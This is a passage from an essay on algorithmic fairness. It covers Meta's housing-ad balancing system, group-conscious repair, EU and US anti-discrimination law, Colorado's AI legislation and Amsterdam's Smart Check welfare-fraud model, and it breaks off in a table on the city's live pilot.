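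The standard of balance is each group's share of all the adverts that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. An advert's "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares and each group's share of the advert's own views. If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but an advert's views are 40 per cent men's and 60 per cent women's, its variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent. About a tenth of its views would have to move from women to men to meet the standard. Users report their own sex, while Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

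The settlement set targets for housing adverts with at least 1,000 views. Variance by sex had to be 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of these adverts, and variance by estimated race had to meet the same limit for 81 per cent. Meta paid an outside firm, Guidehouse, to confirm that it met the targets. Guidehouse worked from figures that Meta supplied and did not run adverts of its own.

Imana and colleagues ran their own adverts, placing each one twice, for a day and $20 each time, once with the system switched on and once without. They switched it on by labelling the adverts as housing adverts, although they were for other things, such as a hair product, golf and two universities. They sent the adverts to lists of North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women, and made 36 such comparisons.

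The system met the settlement's requirements. Variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 comparisons without the system, but with it fell below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by sex was mostly low to begin with. One weakness is that outsiders can't see Meta's standard of balance, so the researchers estimated it from the average of the corrected adverts, which made those adverts likely to look well balanced. But very different adverts, which had skewed in different directions, ended up with similar audiences, which would be hard to explain if the system did nothing.

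On average, an advert reached 9.8 per cent fewer people with the system on, and reaching each person cost 12 per cent more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advert, fewer people in both groups saw it. This is the kind of levelling down that Zhang and Hosoi warn about in their model. The experiment was small, and the two copies of each advert went to different people, so competition from other advertisers may have affected some results. Even so, the drop in reach and the rise in cost were mostly consistent.

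Meta had voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, for which the settlement set no targets, but it seemed to do much less there. Without the system, 60 to 65 per cent of the people who saw the hair-product advert were Black. Labelling the advert as housing lowered the share to about 44 per cent, close to the estimated standard, but labelling it as a job or credit advert left it at 55 to 60 per cent. The researchers tested only one advert in this way, with three repetitions, but the result suggests that the legal targets mattered more than the technology.

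The targets also had gaps. They counted views instead of people, so an advert that 100 men saw once and one woman saw 100 times would count as balanced. They also gave every advert the same weight, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues looked at about 33,000 political adverts on Meta's platforms and found that the largest 19 per cent received 79 per cent of all views. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the 81 per cent target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers did not claim that it had done so.

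They also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns aimed at Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most of the 36 comparisons with Meta's system, this reached more people in every group for the same money. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. Few advertisers know the race of the people they want to reach, but Meta could use its own estimates to divide the money for them. The experiment is good evidence that Meta's design caused the lost reach and that fairness didn't require it.

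Either method can only change who hears about a flat. Neither would have helped Sandy to pay her deposit.

### More places or better predictions

An institution with money to spend on fairness can also use it to help more people, which sometimes does more good than making predictions more accurate. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) treats prediction as one of several ways to improve people's lives, alongside expanding access to help and making that help more effective. For several standard statistical models, the paper derives the conditions that determine whether expanding access or improving predictions adds more to welfare.

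Suppose a city has 100 places in a scheme like the one in Los Angeles, and 24 of every 100 people its model selects would otherwise lose their homes. If the scheme works for half of those people, it prevents 12 cases of homelessness. The city could improve on this in three ways:

| Change | Cases prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| A better model, which finds 36 people who would lose their homes instead of 24 | 18 |
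| Better help, which works for 75% of those people instead of 50% | 18 |
| 100 more places, with 22 more such people among those selected | 23 |

Doubling the number of places does the most good here, even though the second hundred people are at slightly lower risk than the first. It also lowers the stakes, as Green recommends, because a low score excludes fewer people.

But at $12,000 each, the extra hundred places would cost $1.2 million a year and prevent 11 more cases, or about $109,000 per case. The better model would prevent six more, so it would cost less per case in its first year if its price were below about $650,000. The comparison would favour the model more in later years, because the city would pay for the extra places every year but for most of the work on the model only once.

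## Treating groups differently in order to repair

Meta estimated its users' race to balance the audiences for housing adverts, and the kidney network gave waiting time back only to candidates listed as Black. Some people object to any such sorting because much of the injustice began with sorting people by race. A system is group-blind if the people who build and run it use no information about group membership, and group-conscious if they do.

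Institutions can use group data in three ways. An auditor can compare a system's results for men and women without changing any decision. A developer can include group membership when training a model, so that the model learns where the same fact predicts different outcomes in different groups. A bank can set different thresholds, for example approving one group's applicants at a score of 0.78 and everyone else's at 0.83. Someone can support audits and oppose separate thresholds without contradiction.

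### What a model loses when it ignores the group

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) imagine a technology company that predicts job performance partly from the number of optional computer science courses an applicant took. Minority students felt alienated in those classes and took fewer of them, so the course count is a poor measure of their ability.

| Applicants | Number | Would do the job well |
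|---|---|---|
| Majority, many courses | 120 | 90 (75%) |
| Majority, few courses | 120 | 30 (25%) |
| Minority, many courses | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| Minority, few courses | 40 | 20 (50%) |

Half of each group would do the job well, and the company has 144 jobs. A group-blind model predicts performance only from the number of courses applicants have taken. Of those with many courses, 73 per cent do well, compared with 31 per cent of those with few. The company therefore hires all 128 applicants with many courses and picks the other 16 at random from the rest. A model that also uses each applicant's group ranks minority applicants above majority applicants with few courses.

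| What the model uses | Majority hired | Minority hired | Hires who do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses only | 132 of 240 (55%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 99 |
| Courses and group | 120 of 240 (50%) | 24 of 48 (50%) | 102 |
| Neither | 120 of 240 (50%) | 24 of 48 (50%) | 72 |

Ignoring group membership creates a gap of 30 percentage points between equally able groups and makes the company miss out on three good employees. The company could close the gap by deleting the course numbers as well, but it would then be hiring at random. It could also keep the model that ignores group membership and set a lower threshold for minority applicants. That would work here because their scores are misleading, but nobody could know the scores were misleading without first looking at the results by group.

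Using group data in training can also preserve an injustice. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a risk tool that assessed men and women separately, because a single model would overestimate how often women reoffend. Ho and Xiang consider the possibility that courts had been more lenient towards women than towards men who did the same things. Women's lower reconviction rate would then partly reflect that leniency, and separate models would reproduce it. A developer therefore needs some idea of why the groups differ before using group data.

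### The argument for seeing the group

The case for group-conscious repair has five steps:

1. An injustice has disadvantaged people because of their group.
2. The disadvantage shows up in ordinary facts such as grades, savings and addresses, so a rule that uses these facts and ignores the group will pass it on.
3. To correct this, an institution has to find out whom the rule misjudges or holds back, and it can't do so without group data.
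4. The institution has a reason to correct it.
5. So the institution has a reason to use group data, which other reasons may outweigh.

The second and third steps are true less often than supporters tend to assume. Obermeyer's team changed their model's target and nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected, still without using race as an input. But the researchers needed to know patients' race to discover the problem. The argument is therefore strongest for audits. It also supports using group data in training when the same fact means different things in different groups, as with the computer science courses. It is weaker for separate thresholds, because an institution should first check whether a better target, a better predictor or a structural intervention would solve the problem.

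An employer might also reject the fourth step, arguing that it didn't make anyone feel alienated at university. That may affect how much the employer owes, but fixing a model that overlooks good applicants is in its own interest.

### Measures that preserve the status quo

The choice of fairness measure can determine whether an audit reveals a disparity. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide these measures into "bias-preserving" and "bias-transforming" ones, according to how they handle inequality already in the data.

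The firm in the earlier hiring example hired 80 of 800 men and 10 of 200 equally qualified women. A model that predicted these decisions perfectly would make no errors about either sex, so it would have error-rate parity, yet it would select men at twice the rate of women. Error-rate parity is bias-preserving here because it treats the firm's old decisions as correct. Equal selection rates would be bias-transforming because the firm could achieve them only by changing whom it hires.

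Wachter and colleagues' main example is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to set A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped pupils from sitting the exams. A-level grades largely decide university places. The algorithm fitted pupils' grades to their school's earlier results. If nobody at a school had recently done better than a B in mathematics, an outstanding pupil there could find it very hard to get an A. Grades rose at small private schools and fell at large state schools, which have historically taught more poor and minority pupils. One pupil, Jade, had hoped to study mathematics at Cambridge but received a low grade.

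After a public outcry, pupils received the grades their teachers had predicted. Wachter and colleagues regard this as fixing a technical fault while leaving the unequal schooling untouched. They also point out that the algorithm had worked as designed, since it was meant to reproduce the historical pattern.

Wachter and colleagues argue that European Union law aims at both formal equality, which means applying the same rule to everyone, and substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that hold groups back. Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. An organisation that chooses a bias-preserving measure may therefore have to justify the disparity it leaves in place. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures.

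Their labels need some care. If a hospital's target is a sound measure of illness, patients need accurate predictions, and equal selection rates could deny places to a sicker group. A bias-transforming measure can also do harm, as when equal selection rates led a bank to make loans that lowered a disadvantaged group's credit scores.

EU courts also limit how strongly employers can favour an under-represented group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer could still choose a particular man for reasons specific to him. A fixed bonus built into a scoring model looks more like the Bremen rule.

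### Who pays and who gains

A common objection to group-conscious repair is that individuals should not bear the burden of a remedy for a group. In the computer science example, 12 majority applicants lose jobs they would have got under the blind model. Their complaint is weak, because they were ahead only as a result of the model's errors about other applicants. Each had a 25 per cent chance of doing well, while the people who replaced them had a 50 per cent chance.

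The complaint is stronger if past injustice has left minority applicants less prepared. Suppose a company hires someone with a 40 per cent chance of doing well over someone with a 50 per cent chance. The rejected applicant didn't cause the injustice, and the company has in effect chosen him to bear part of the burden of repairing it. One reply is that he had no right to the job, since employers often pass over the applicant with the highest score. Another is that he may have benefited from unequal schools. Both replies weaken his complaint but don't remove it, so the company still has a reason to limit what it asks of people like him. It could set an end date for the adjustment, keep it no larger than the evidence supports, or pay to train more people.

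The best-off members of a group may also gain the most. If a university lowers its required mark from 80 to 75 for a disadvantaged group, it will admit a student who scored 76 at a good school but not one who scored 50 at a school without a mathematics teacher. The university can also consider schools and family income, but these can't fully replace group data, because a letting agent may still turn away a well-paid tenant for being Black. The objection is serious if the university wants to reduce deprivation, but less so if it is making up for its own discrimination.

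### Fixed categories and overlapping groups

An institution that treats groups differently has to assign people to them, and it may come to treat its categories as natural facts. *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this worry. Hoffmann and Hampton object that fairness research treats race and gender as fixed, independent variables, and Kong adds that it turns them into static labels detached from the history of racism and sexism.

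An institution can reduce this danger by recording how someone was treated instead of what they supposedly are. The kidney correction relied on how a laboratory had once classified the patient, which people could find out without a theory of race. Refusing to record race wouldn't make the category disappear if landlords and police officers kept using it.

A different problem arises for people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Mirsch and colleagues describe *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women alleged that the company had hired no Black women before 1964. General Motors had hired White women and Black men, and the court refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim.

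An auditor can make the same mistake. Suppose 100 White men, 100 White women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for a job, and a model accepts every White woman and every Black man but nobody else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race. An auditor who checked race and sex separately would find nothing wrong, although the model had rejected every Black woman and every White man. Computer scientists call this "fairness gerrymandering".

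The obvious remedy is to check every combination of traits, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten traits with two values each produce 1,024 subgroups, so a bank with 5,000 applicants would have about five people in each on average. If the bank checks only subgroups large enough for reliable statistics, it will miss small groups that may be treated worst. Improving fairness for one subgroup can also reduce it for others that the correction method does not address, according to a comparison of eleven methods cited by Mirsch and colleagues.

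Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, think the search for more subgroups overlooks much of what matters. They ask whether a Black woman who has been racially profiled would care that errors were spread more equally if she had little chance to contest them. They recommend that developers work with the communities a system affects and study who holds power over them. This could at least help an auditor decide which of the 1,024 subgroups to examine, because residents often know which of their neighbours officials treat badly. Counting is still necessary for groups whose members have no way to find one another.

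### Sensitive data in the European Union

Group data can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect, as the Dutch tax administration's use of nationality did. Vethman and colleagues describe a similar case in France, where a welfare-fraud system disproportionately flagged people from low-income and immigrant backgrounds. Data that an auditor uses to protect a minority can also help an official target that minority. Deleting the data protects people only partly, because surnames and addresses often reveal much the same information.

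A better safeguard is to control who can use the data and for what. EU data-protection law normally forbids organisations to process information about people's ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, passed in 2024, adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. They may use such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on several conditions:

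- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The developer protects the data, limits who can see it and does not pass it to anyone else.
- The developer deletes it once the bias has been corrected or the storage period ends.
- The developer records why it needed the data.

The moral idea is that people should have to reveal their group only as far as this helps protect them. The article does not cover whether a bank may then use separate thresholds, which remains a question for non-discrimination law.

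In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this permission to a new article and extending it to other AI systems and to organisations that use them. That would make it easier for an employer to audit a tool it had bought, but it would also let more organisations handle sensitive data. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act's implementation.

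### Affirmative action by algorithm

American law is much more restrictive about separate thresholds. Ho and Xiang argued in 2020 that courts would probably treat most methods of correcting algorithms as a form of affirmative action, which means deliberately favouring members of disadvantaged groups in competition for jobs, contracts or university places.

Their main evidence was two 2003 Supreme Court decisions about the University of Michigan. In *Gratz*, the Court rejected an admissions system that gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. In *Grutter*, it allowed the law school to consider race as part of a flexible review of each applicant. An algorithm can't easily use race in this flexible way, because any weight it gives to race is a number. Separate credit thresholds by race would also break the federal ban on race-based lending decisions,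 and in 1991 Congress outlawed adjusting employment test scores by race.

Two moral principles conflict in these cases. Anticlassification is the principle that the law should stop institutions from sorting people by race or sex, whatever the purpose. Antisubordination is the principle that the law should protect groups that others have kept down, which may require treating people differently. Ho and Xiang write that the courts have turned sharply towards anticlassification.

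Ho and Xiang thought the best remaining defence lay in cases about government contracts, which allowed a city to favour minority-owned firms if it had strong evidence of discrimination in which it had played a part. Suppose such firms make up 20 per cent of qualified builders but receive 8 per cent of the contracts. If the city can show that its own practices caused the gap, it may be able to adjust their bids until the gap closes. Ho and Xiang proposed sizing corrections to algorithms in the same way. If Michigan had found that its preference for the children of former students put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have had a reason to add 20 points to their scores.

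This gives designers a definite answer to how large a correction should be, a question *Algorithmic Reparation* left open. But it leaves out much of what Young meant by structural injustice. Ho and Xiang consider an agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's data. The model may copy the company's bias, but the agency will struggle to show that it was itself responsible for that bias.

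The Supreme Court went further in June 2023, ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering race in admissions, even as one factor among many. Chief Justice Roberts objected that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure, their racial categories were crude and their programmes had no clear end. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and a university may give them credit for the courage or determination they showed.

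The ruling largely ruled out the approach that *Grutter* had allowed. The Court still accepted that government may use race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, so Ho and Xiang's proposal survives in principle, at least for institutions that can prove their own wrongdoing. The moral idea behind the ruling is that each person should be judged as an individual, and that only an identified wrong can justify an exception, not the general injustice of society, however severe.

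### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Someone who rejects separate thresholds can still want institutions to stop using rules that needlessly harm one group. Disparate-impact law targets such rules. The Supreme Court adopted it for employment in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, after a company required a high-school diploma for jobs that people without one could do well. The requirement excluded far more Black workers than White ones. An employer sued on these grounds has to show that its rule is necessary for the job, even if it did not intend to discriminate.

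In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to move away from enforcing disparate-impact rules. Several decisions followed, including the health department's decision in July 2026 to end disparate-impact liability under Title VI.

- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
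- The Education Department did the same in July, so it now treats a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) explains.
- The Federal Trade Commission ended enforcement in August, as reported by Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

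The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders, has also cut back its rules. According to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued on 29 October because the bureau had removed or narrowed three protections. The bureau has also withdrawn advice on voluntary repair, dropping a 2020 guide for lenders that wanted to offer special credit programmes to underserved communities, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

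Some disparate-impact protections remain despite the retreat. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015, so workers and tenants can still sue. Title VI covers hospitals and schools that receive federal money, but the Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under its disparate-impact regulations, so few people can act once the agencies stop enforcing them. States can still enforce their own laws. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that 14 attorneys general promised in September to continue enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, work, education and health care.

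The health department's worry that such liability pushes institutions towards racial balancing has some basis. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been promoted, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. But an institution can often reduce a disparity by using a better rule for everyone. A hospital can do this by predicting illness instead of cost, without giving any patient extra points for race.

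### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to make companies directly responsible for preventing such disparities. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, whether or not it was intended. The act also exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

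The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that the duty to prevent unequal results would force companies to discriminate. It also objected that the exemption would make liability depend on which group a system favoured, as described in PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*. The first argument overlooks that a company may be able to choose a better target. The asymmetry raised in the second is real, and supporters of antisubordination would defend it, while supporters of anticlassification could not accept it.

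According to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI law on 27 April. The state then replaced the law on 14 May, before it had taken effect. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 companies in Colorado are preparing for it. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another year to comply.

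DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the state's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, instead gives rights to individuals. A company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the result goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The affected person can then correct inaccurate data and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for a review by someone who is trained, has the power to change the decision and does not simply defer to the system. Existing state discrimination law still applies, and using an algorithm is no defence.

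The tenant whom the bank scored at 0.72 could therefore correct a missed payment it had recorded by mistake, but not the score itself, because the law excludes predictions and scores. These rights reflect the idea that people should have a chance to answer decisions made about them, which offers some protection against domination. They are less useful for detecting a pattern across a group, because if 300 tenants from the same group ask for reviews, 300 reviewers may each see one reasonable refusal. The law requires companies to keep compliance records for three years, but not to compare results between groups.

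## Whether the system should exist at all

Colorado's new law entitles people to explanations and reviews, and a lender can reduce the penalty for a late payment. Such reforms leave the institution's system in use. Some critics think an institution should sometimes stop using its system, even if the system treats every group alike. They argue that equality concerns how people relate to one another as well as what they receive.

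### Equality as a relationship

In 1999 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they arise from morally arbitrary circumstances, such as the family someone is born into. She proposed relational equality instead, the view that justice requires people to be able to deal with one another as equals. Suppose a husband gives his wife half of the household's income but could stop at any time without her having any way to object. They have equal shares, but she depends on his goodwill.

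*It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) argues that many complaints about algorithmic fairness research, including complaints about surveillance, are really about relational equality. An auditor may find this kind of equality hard to apply, because nobody can calculate a person's standing from a spreadsheet. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) also objects that relational egalitarians have no comparably worked-out theory of fairness.

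Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, makes the idea more definite by applying Young's work to digital systems. Young valued self-development and self-determination. Oppression blocks self-development, which is the ability to learn and use satisfying skills where others recognise them. Domination blocks self-determination, which is having a say in the rules one lives under. Naudts finds all five of Young's forms of oppression in the digital economy.

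| Form of oppression | What it means | An example from Naudts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Some people's work mainly benefits others, who control it | Low-paid workers label violent content with little psychological support |
| Powerlessness | People have no authority over the rules that govern them | Those whom a system ranks can seldom question its categories |
| Marginalisation | Society shuts people out of taking part | A Boston app found potholes through smartphones, which fewer poor and older residents owned |
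| Cultural imperialism | A dominant group's experience becomes the norm | Airport scanners assume one standard of male and female bodies |
| Violence | Members of a group live with a threat that others tolerate | Trans travellers expect the scanner to trigger an invasive search |

A test that compares decisions across groups would miss several of these. A chatbot might answer everyone equally well and still depend on exploited labellers.

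Naudts also reserves the word "oppression" for social groups whose disadvantages are lasting and systemic. But people whom an algorithm sorts into a short-lived, nameless category can still face domination, so the argument from domination doesn't depend on whether that category counts as a group in Young's sense.

### A model that passes every test

Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 50 in each group contain a serious mistake. Its model flags 80 applications from each group, 40 of which contain such a mistake. Both groups then have the same selection rate (8 per cent), the same share of flagged applications with a mistake (half), and the same error rates. Because serious mistakes are equally common in both groups, the model can pass all the usual fairness tests at once.

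Now suppose officials may demand bank statements from anyone the model flags, or visit their homes without warning. They never explain why they chose someone, and they can lower the threshold whenever they like. If they doubled the number of flags in both groups, the model could still pass. The 1,840 people it did not flag are also exposed to this power. Naudts stresses that domination exists wherever someone can interfere arbitrarily, even if they never do. In Denmark, where authorities use algorithms to look for benefits fraud, one person compared being investigated to "sitting at the end of the gun", according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

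One reply is that welfare officials had these powers long before they had a model. That is true, but a model lets them examine everyone at once and at little cost. A better reply is that a power to investigate is not domination if officials must give reasons, obey limits and answer to an independent appeal body. If so, the argument supports strengthening safeguards first, and getting rid of the system only if the office can't or won't provide them.

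Safeguards may not satisfy the people affected by the system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting longer for a human decision on benefits and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful rejection. People on benefits rejected the AI more often than others did, and telling participants that they could appeal to a human raised trust only slightly. The appeal was hypothetical, so the surveys can't show how people would feel after seeing an appeal work. They do suggest that officials should not guess what recipients think, because people who were not on benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

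### Judging a model or judging an institution

Narayanan, a computer scientist, reaches a similar doubt by looking at how institutions work. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. What matters morally about a decision system is what it does to people, for example by jailing them or stopping their benefits.
2. These effects depend on the institution's goals, its staff, its appeals and its surroundings, as well as on the model.
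3. The same model can therefore have very different effects in different places, as happened when Kentucky's judges responded differently to the same risk scores.
4. So a model's statistical properties reveal little about whether the institution treats people justly.
5. Fairness is a property of the whole institution, and to look for it in the model alone is a category error, which means applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing.

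The fourth step doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A car's brakes can't drive safely, but a mechanic who finds them worn has learned something important about the car. Obermeyer's team found a serious injustice by studying a model's scores, and largely corrected it by changing what the model was trained to predict. Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can serve as diagnostic tools, and gives examples of institutions that responded to such criticism, such as British police who changed a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. His argument works best against the assumption that a system needs no further scrutiny once it passes a fairness test.

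To illustrate this, Narayanan asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Suppose a court jails 10 per cent of Black defendants and 10 per cent of White defendants before trial because of their scores, and half of those jailed in each group would have stayed out of trouble. Neither group has a complaint against the other, but each jailed defendant can still object that the state is locking them up for something they haven't done, on the basis of a score they can't challenge. Jailing people also harms their families and neighbours. Narayanan claims only that the focus on disparities has drawn attention away from these objections, not that they are decisive.

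### A bandage for a bandage

Narayanan thinks many disparities persist because people treat them as faults in a model when their causes lie elsewhere. Sometimes the underlying process is broken. Companies that sell automated hiring tools advertise that they have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, which scores videos of applicants, found that the same person scored much higher when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the video.

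Narayanan suspects that employers buy such tools partly to avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose good workers. If so, the tool is a bandage over a broken hiring process, and correcting its racial bias is "a bandage for a bandage". The tool may also demean applicants, who have to perform for a machine and guess how to score well. Companies mostly use these tools for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres, and rarely for the engineers who build them. Fairness tests usually cover one system at a time, so they can't detect this difference between classes of worker.

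This criticism fits Retorio better than it fits some newer tools. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, applicants for customer-service jobs received more offers when an AI voice agent interviewed them than when a recruiter did. They may still have disliked having to talk to a machine.

In other cases the main fault is that people can't appeal, as with the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Institutions resist adding appeals because appeals require staff, and they often automated to save on staff. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when something goes wrong, cite an instruction in the small print for customers to have a human make the final decision.

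Other questions are difficult for political reasons. One is how far Amazon's delivery areas should offset segregation. Narayanan would leave such questions to public debate, partly because people will resist a redistributive rule that experts have hidden inside a technical standard. But majorities can be unjust, so public support can't be the only test of a rule.

Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, criticises "algorithmic reformism", which redesigns systems without questioning the problems they are meant to solve, and blames the power of large technology companies. Balch argues that algorithms remain unjust because making and using them is fundamentally about profit.

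Doing only a little good is no reason to reject a small fix. A more serious objection is that small fixes block deeper reform by making a bad institution look acceptable. Narayanan admits that this is hard to test. A researcher would need to know what an institution would have done if nobody had improved its model, and two cities rarely differ only in whether a model was improved. Hiring companies got good publicity from bias audits while avoiding questions about whether their tools worked. This shows that the companies found the audits useful, but not that employers would otherwise have fixed their hiring. Attention to biased algorithms can also help reformers, because it is easier to measure bias in one central system than in thousands of separate human decisions.

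### Amsterdam tries to build a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam's Smart Check, a system for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation, is a good test of these arguments because the city tried hard to avoid the usual mistakes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project using documents and data that the city gave to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city developed the system largely in-house, so Balch's explanation in terms of profit fits it badly.

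Dutch welfare recipients had reasons to distrust the authorities long before anyone used algorithms. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a single mother, lost her benefits after a neighbour who worked for the welfare office secretly recorded a male friend's visits. She won in court. Amsterdam continued to send investigators to every applicant's home until 2007. Later, caseworkers picked out suspicious applications, but investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of the cases they examined.

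Work on Smart Check began in 2019. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find mistakes in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year. It also expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection by catching errors before it paid them too much.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 for a further check.

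Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in the training data. City staff had to use their own judgement to decide which past cases counted as "investigation-worthy", and more than half of the cases had that label, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data is likely to flag too many people.

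The city's main fairness measure was the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Groups can be equal on this measure without having error-rate parity. Suppose the model wrongly flags ten of every 100 applicants in each of two groups, but 80 of every 100 have done nothing wrong in the first group and only 50 in the second. An innocent person's risk of being flagged is then 12.5 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second.

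### Removing one bias

In 2022 the city tried the first model on about a year of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for them, to see how often it was wrong. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

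The team responded by reweighting the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff had labelled 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have about 50 such cases. The team then counts each of the other 60 Western applicants as 0.83 and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, so that each group still adds up to about 100. A model trained on the reweighted data is less likely to treat facts associated with non-Western applicants as warning signs.

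Reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Before reweighting, 39.6 per cent of the model's flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3 per cent for others, and reweighting widened that difference.

### The people who said no

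The city asked for advice from its data-protection bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing so much personal data was disproportionate.

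The city removed age and some other variables in response, but continued the project. According to its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played "a crucial role". This is true of the model's design but misleading about whether the system should exist, since the council had asked the city to stop. Naudts warns of "participation-washing", in which an institution invites people to speak so that it can say it has considered every view. That charge may be too harsh here, because Amsterdam's staff did make real changes. Still, the council could influence which facts the model used but not whether the city would use it on people like them, and the second decision was more important from the standpoint of relational equality.

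Elected politicians had little more say. According to the Pulitzer Center, city council members heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

### The live pilot

The city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in 2023. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Comparison | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in tests | Live pilot |
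|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parenthood | Not reported | Full-time parents | Full-time parents, by more | Applicants with children |

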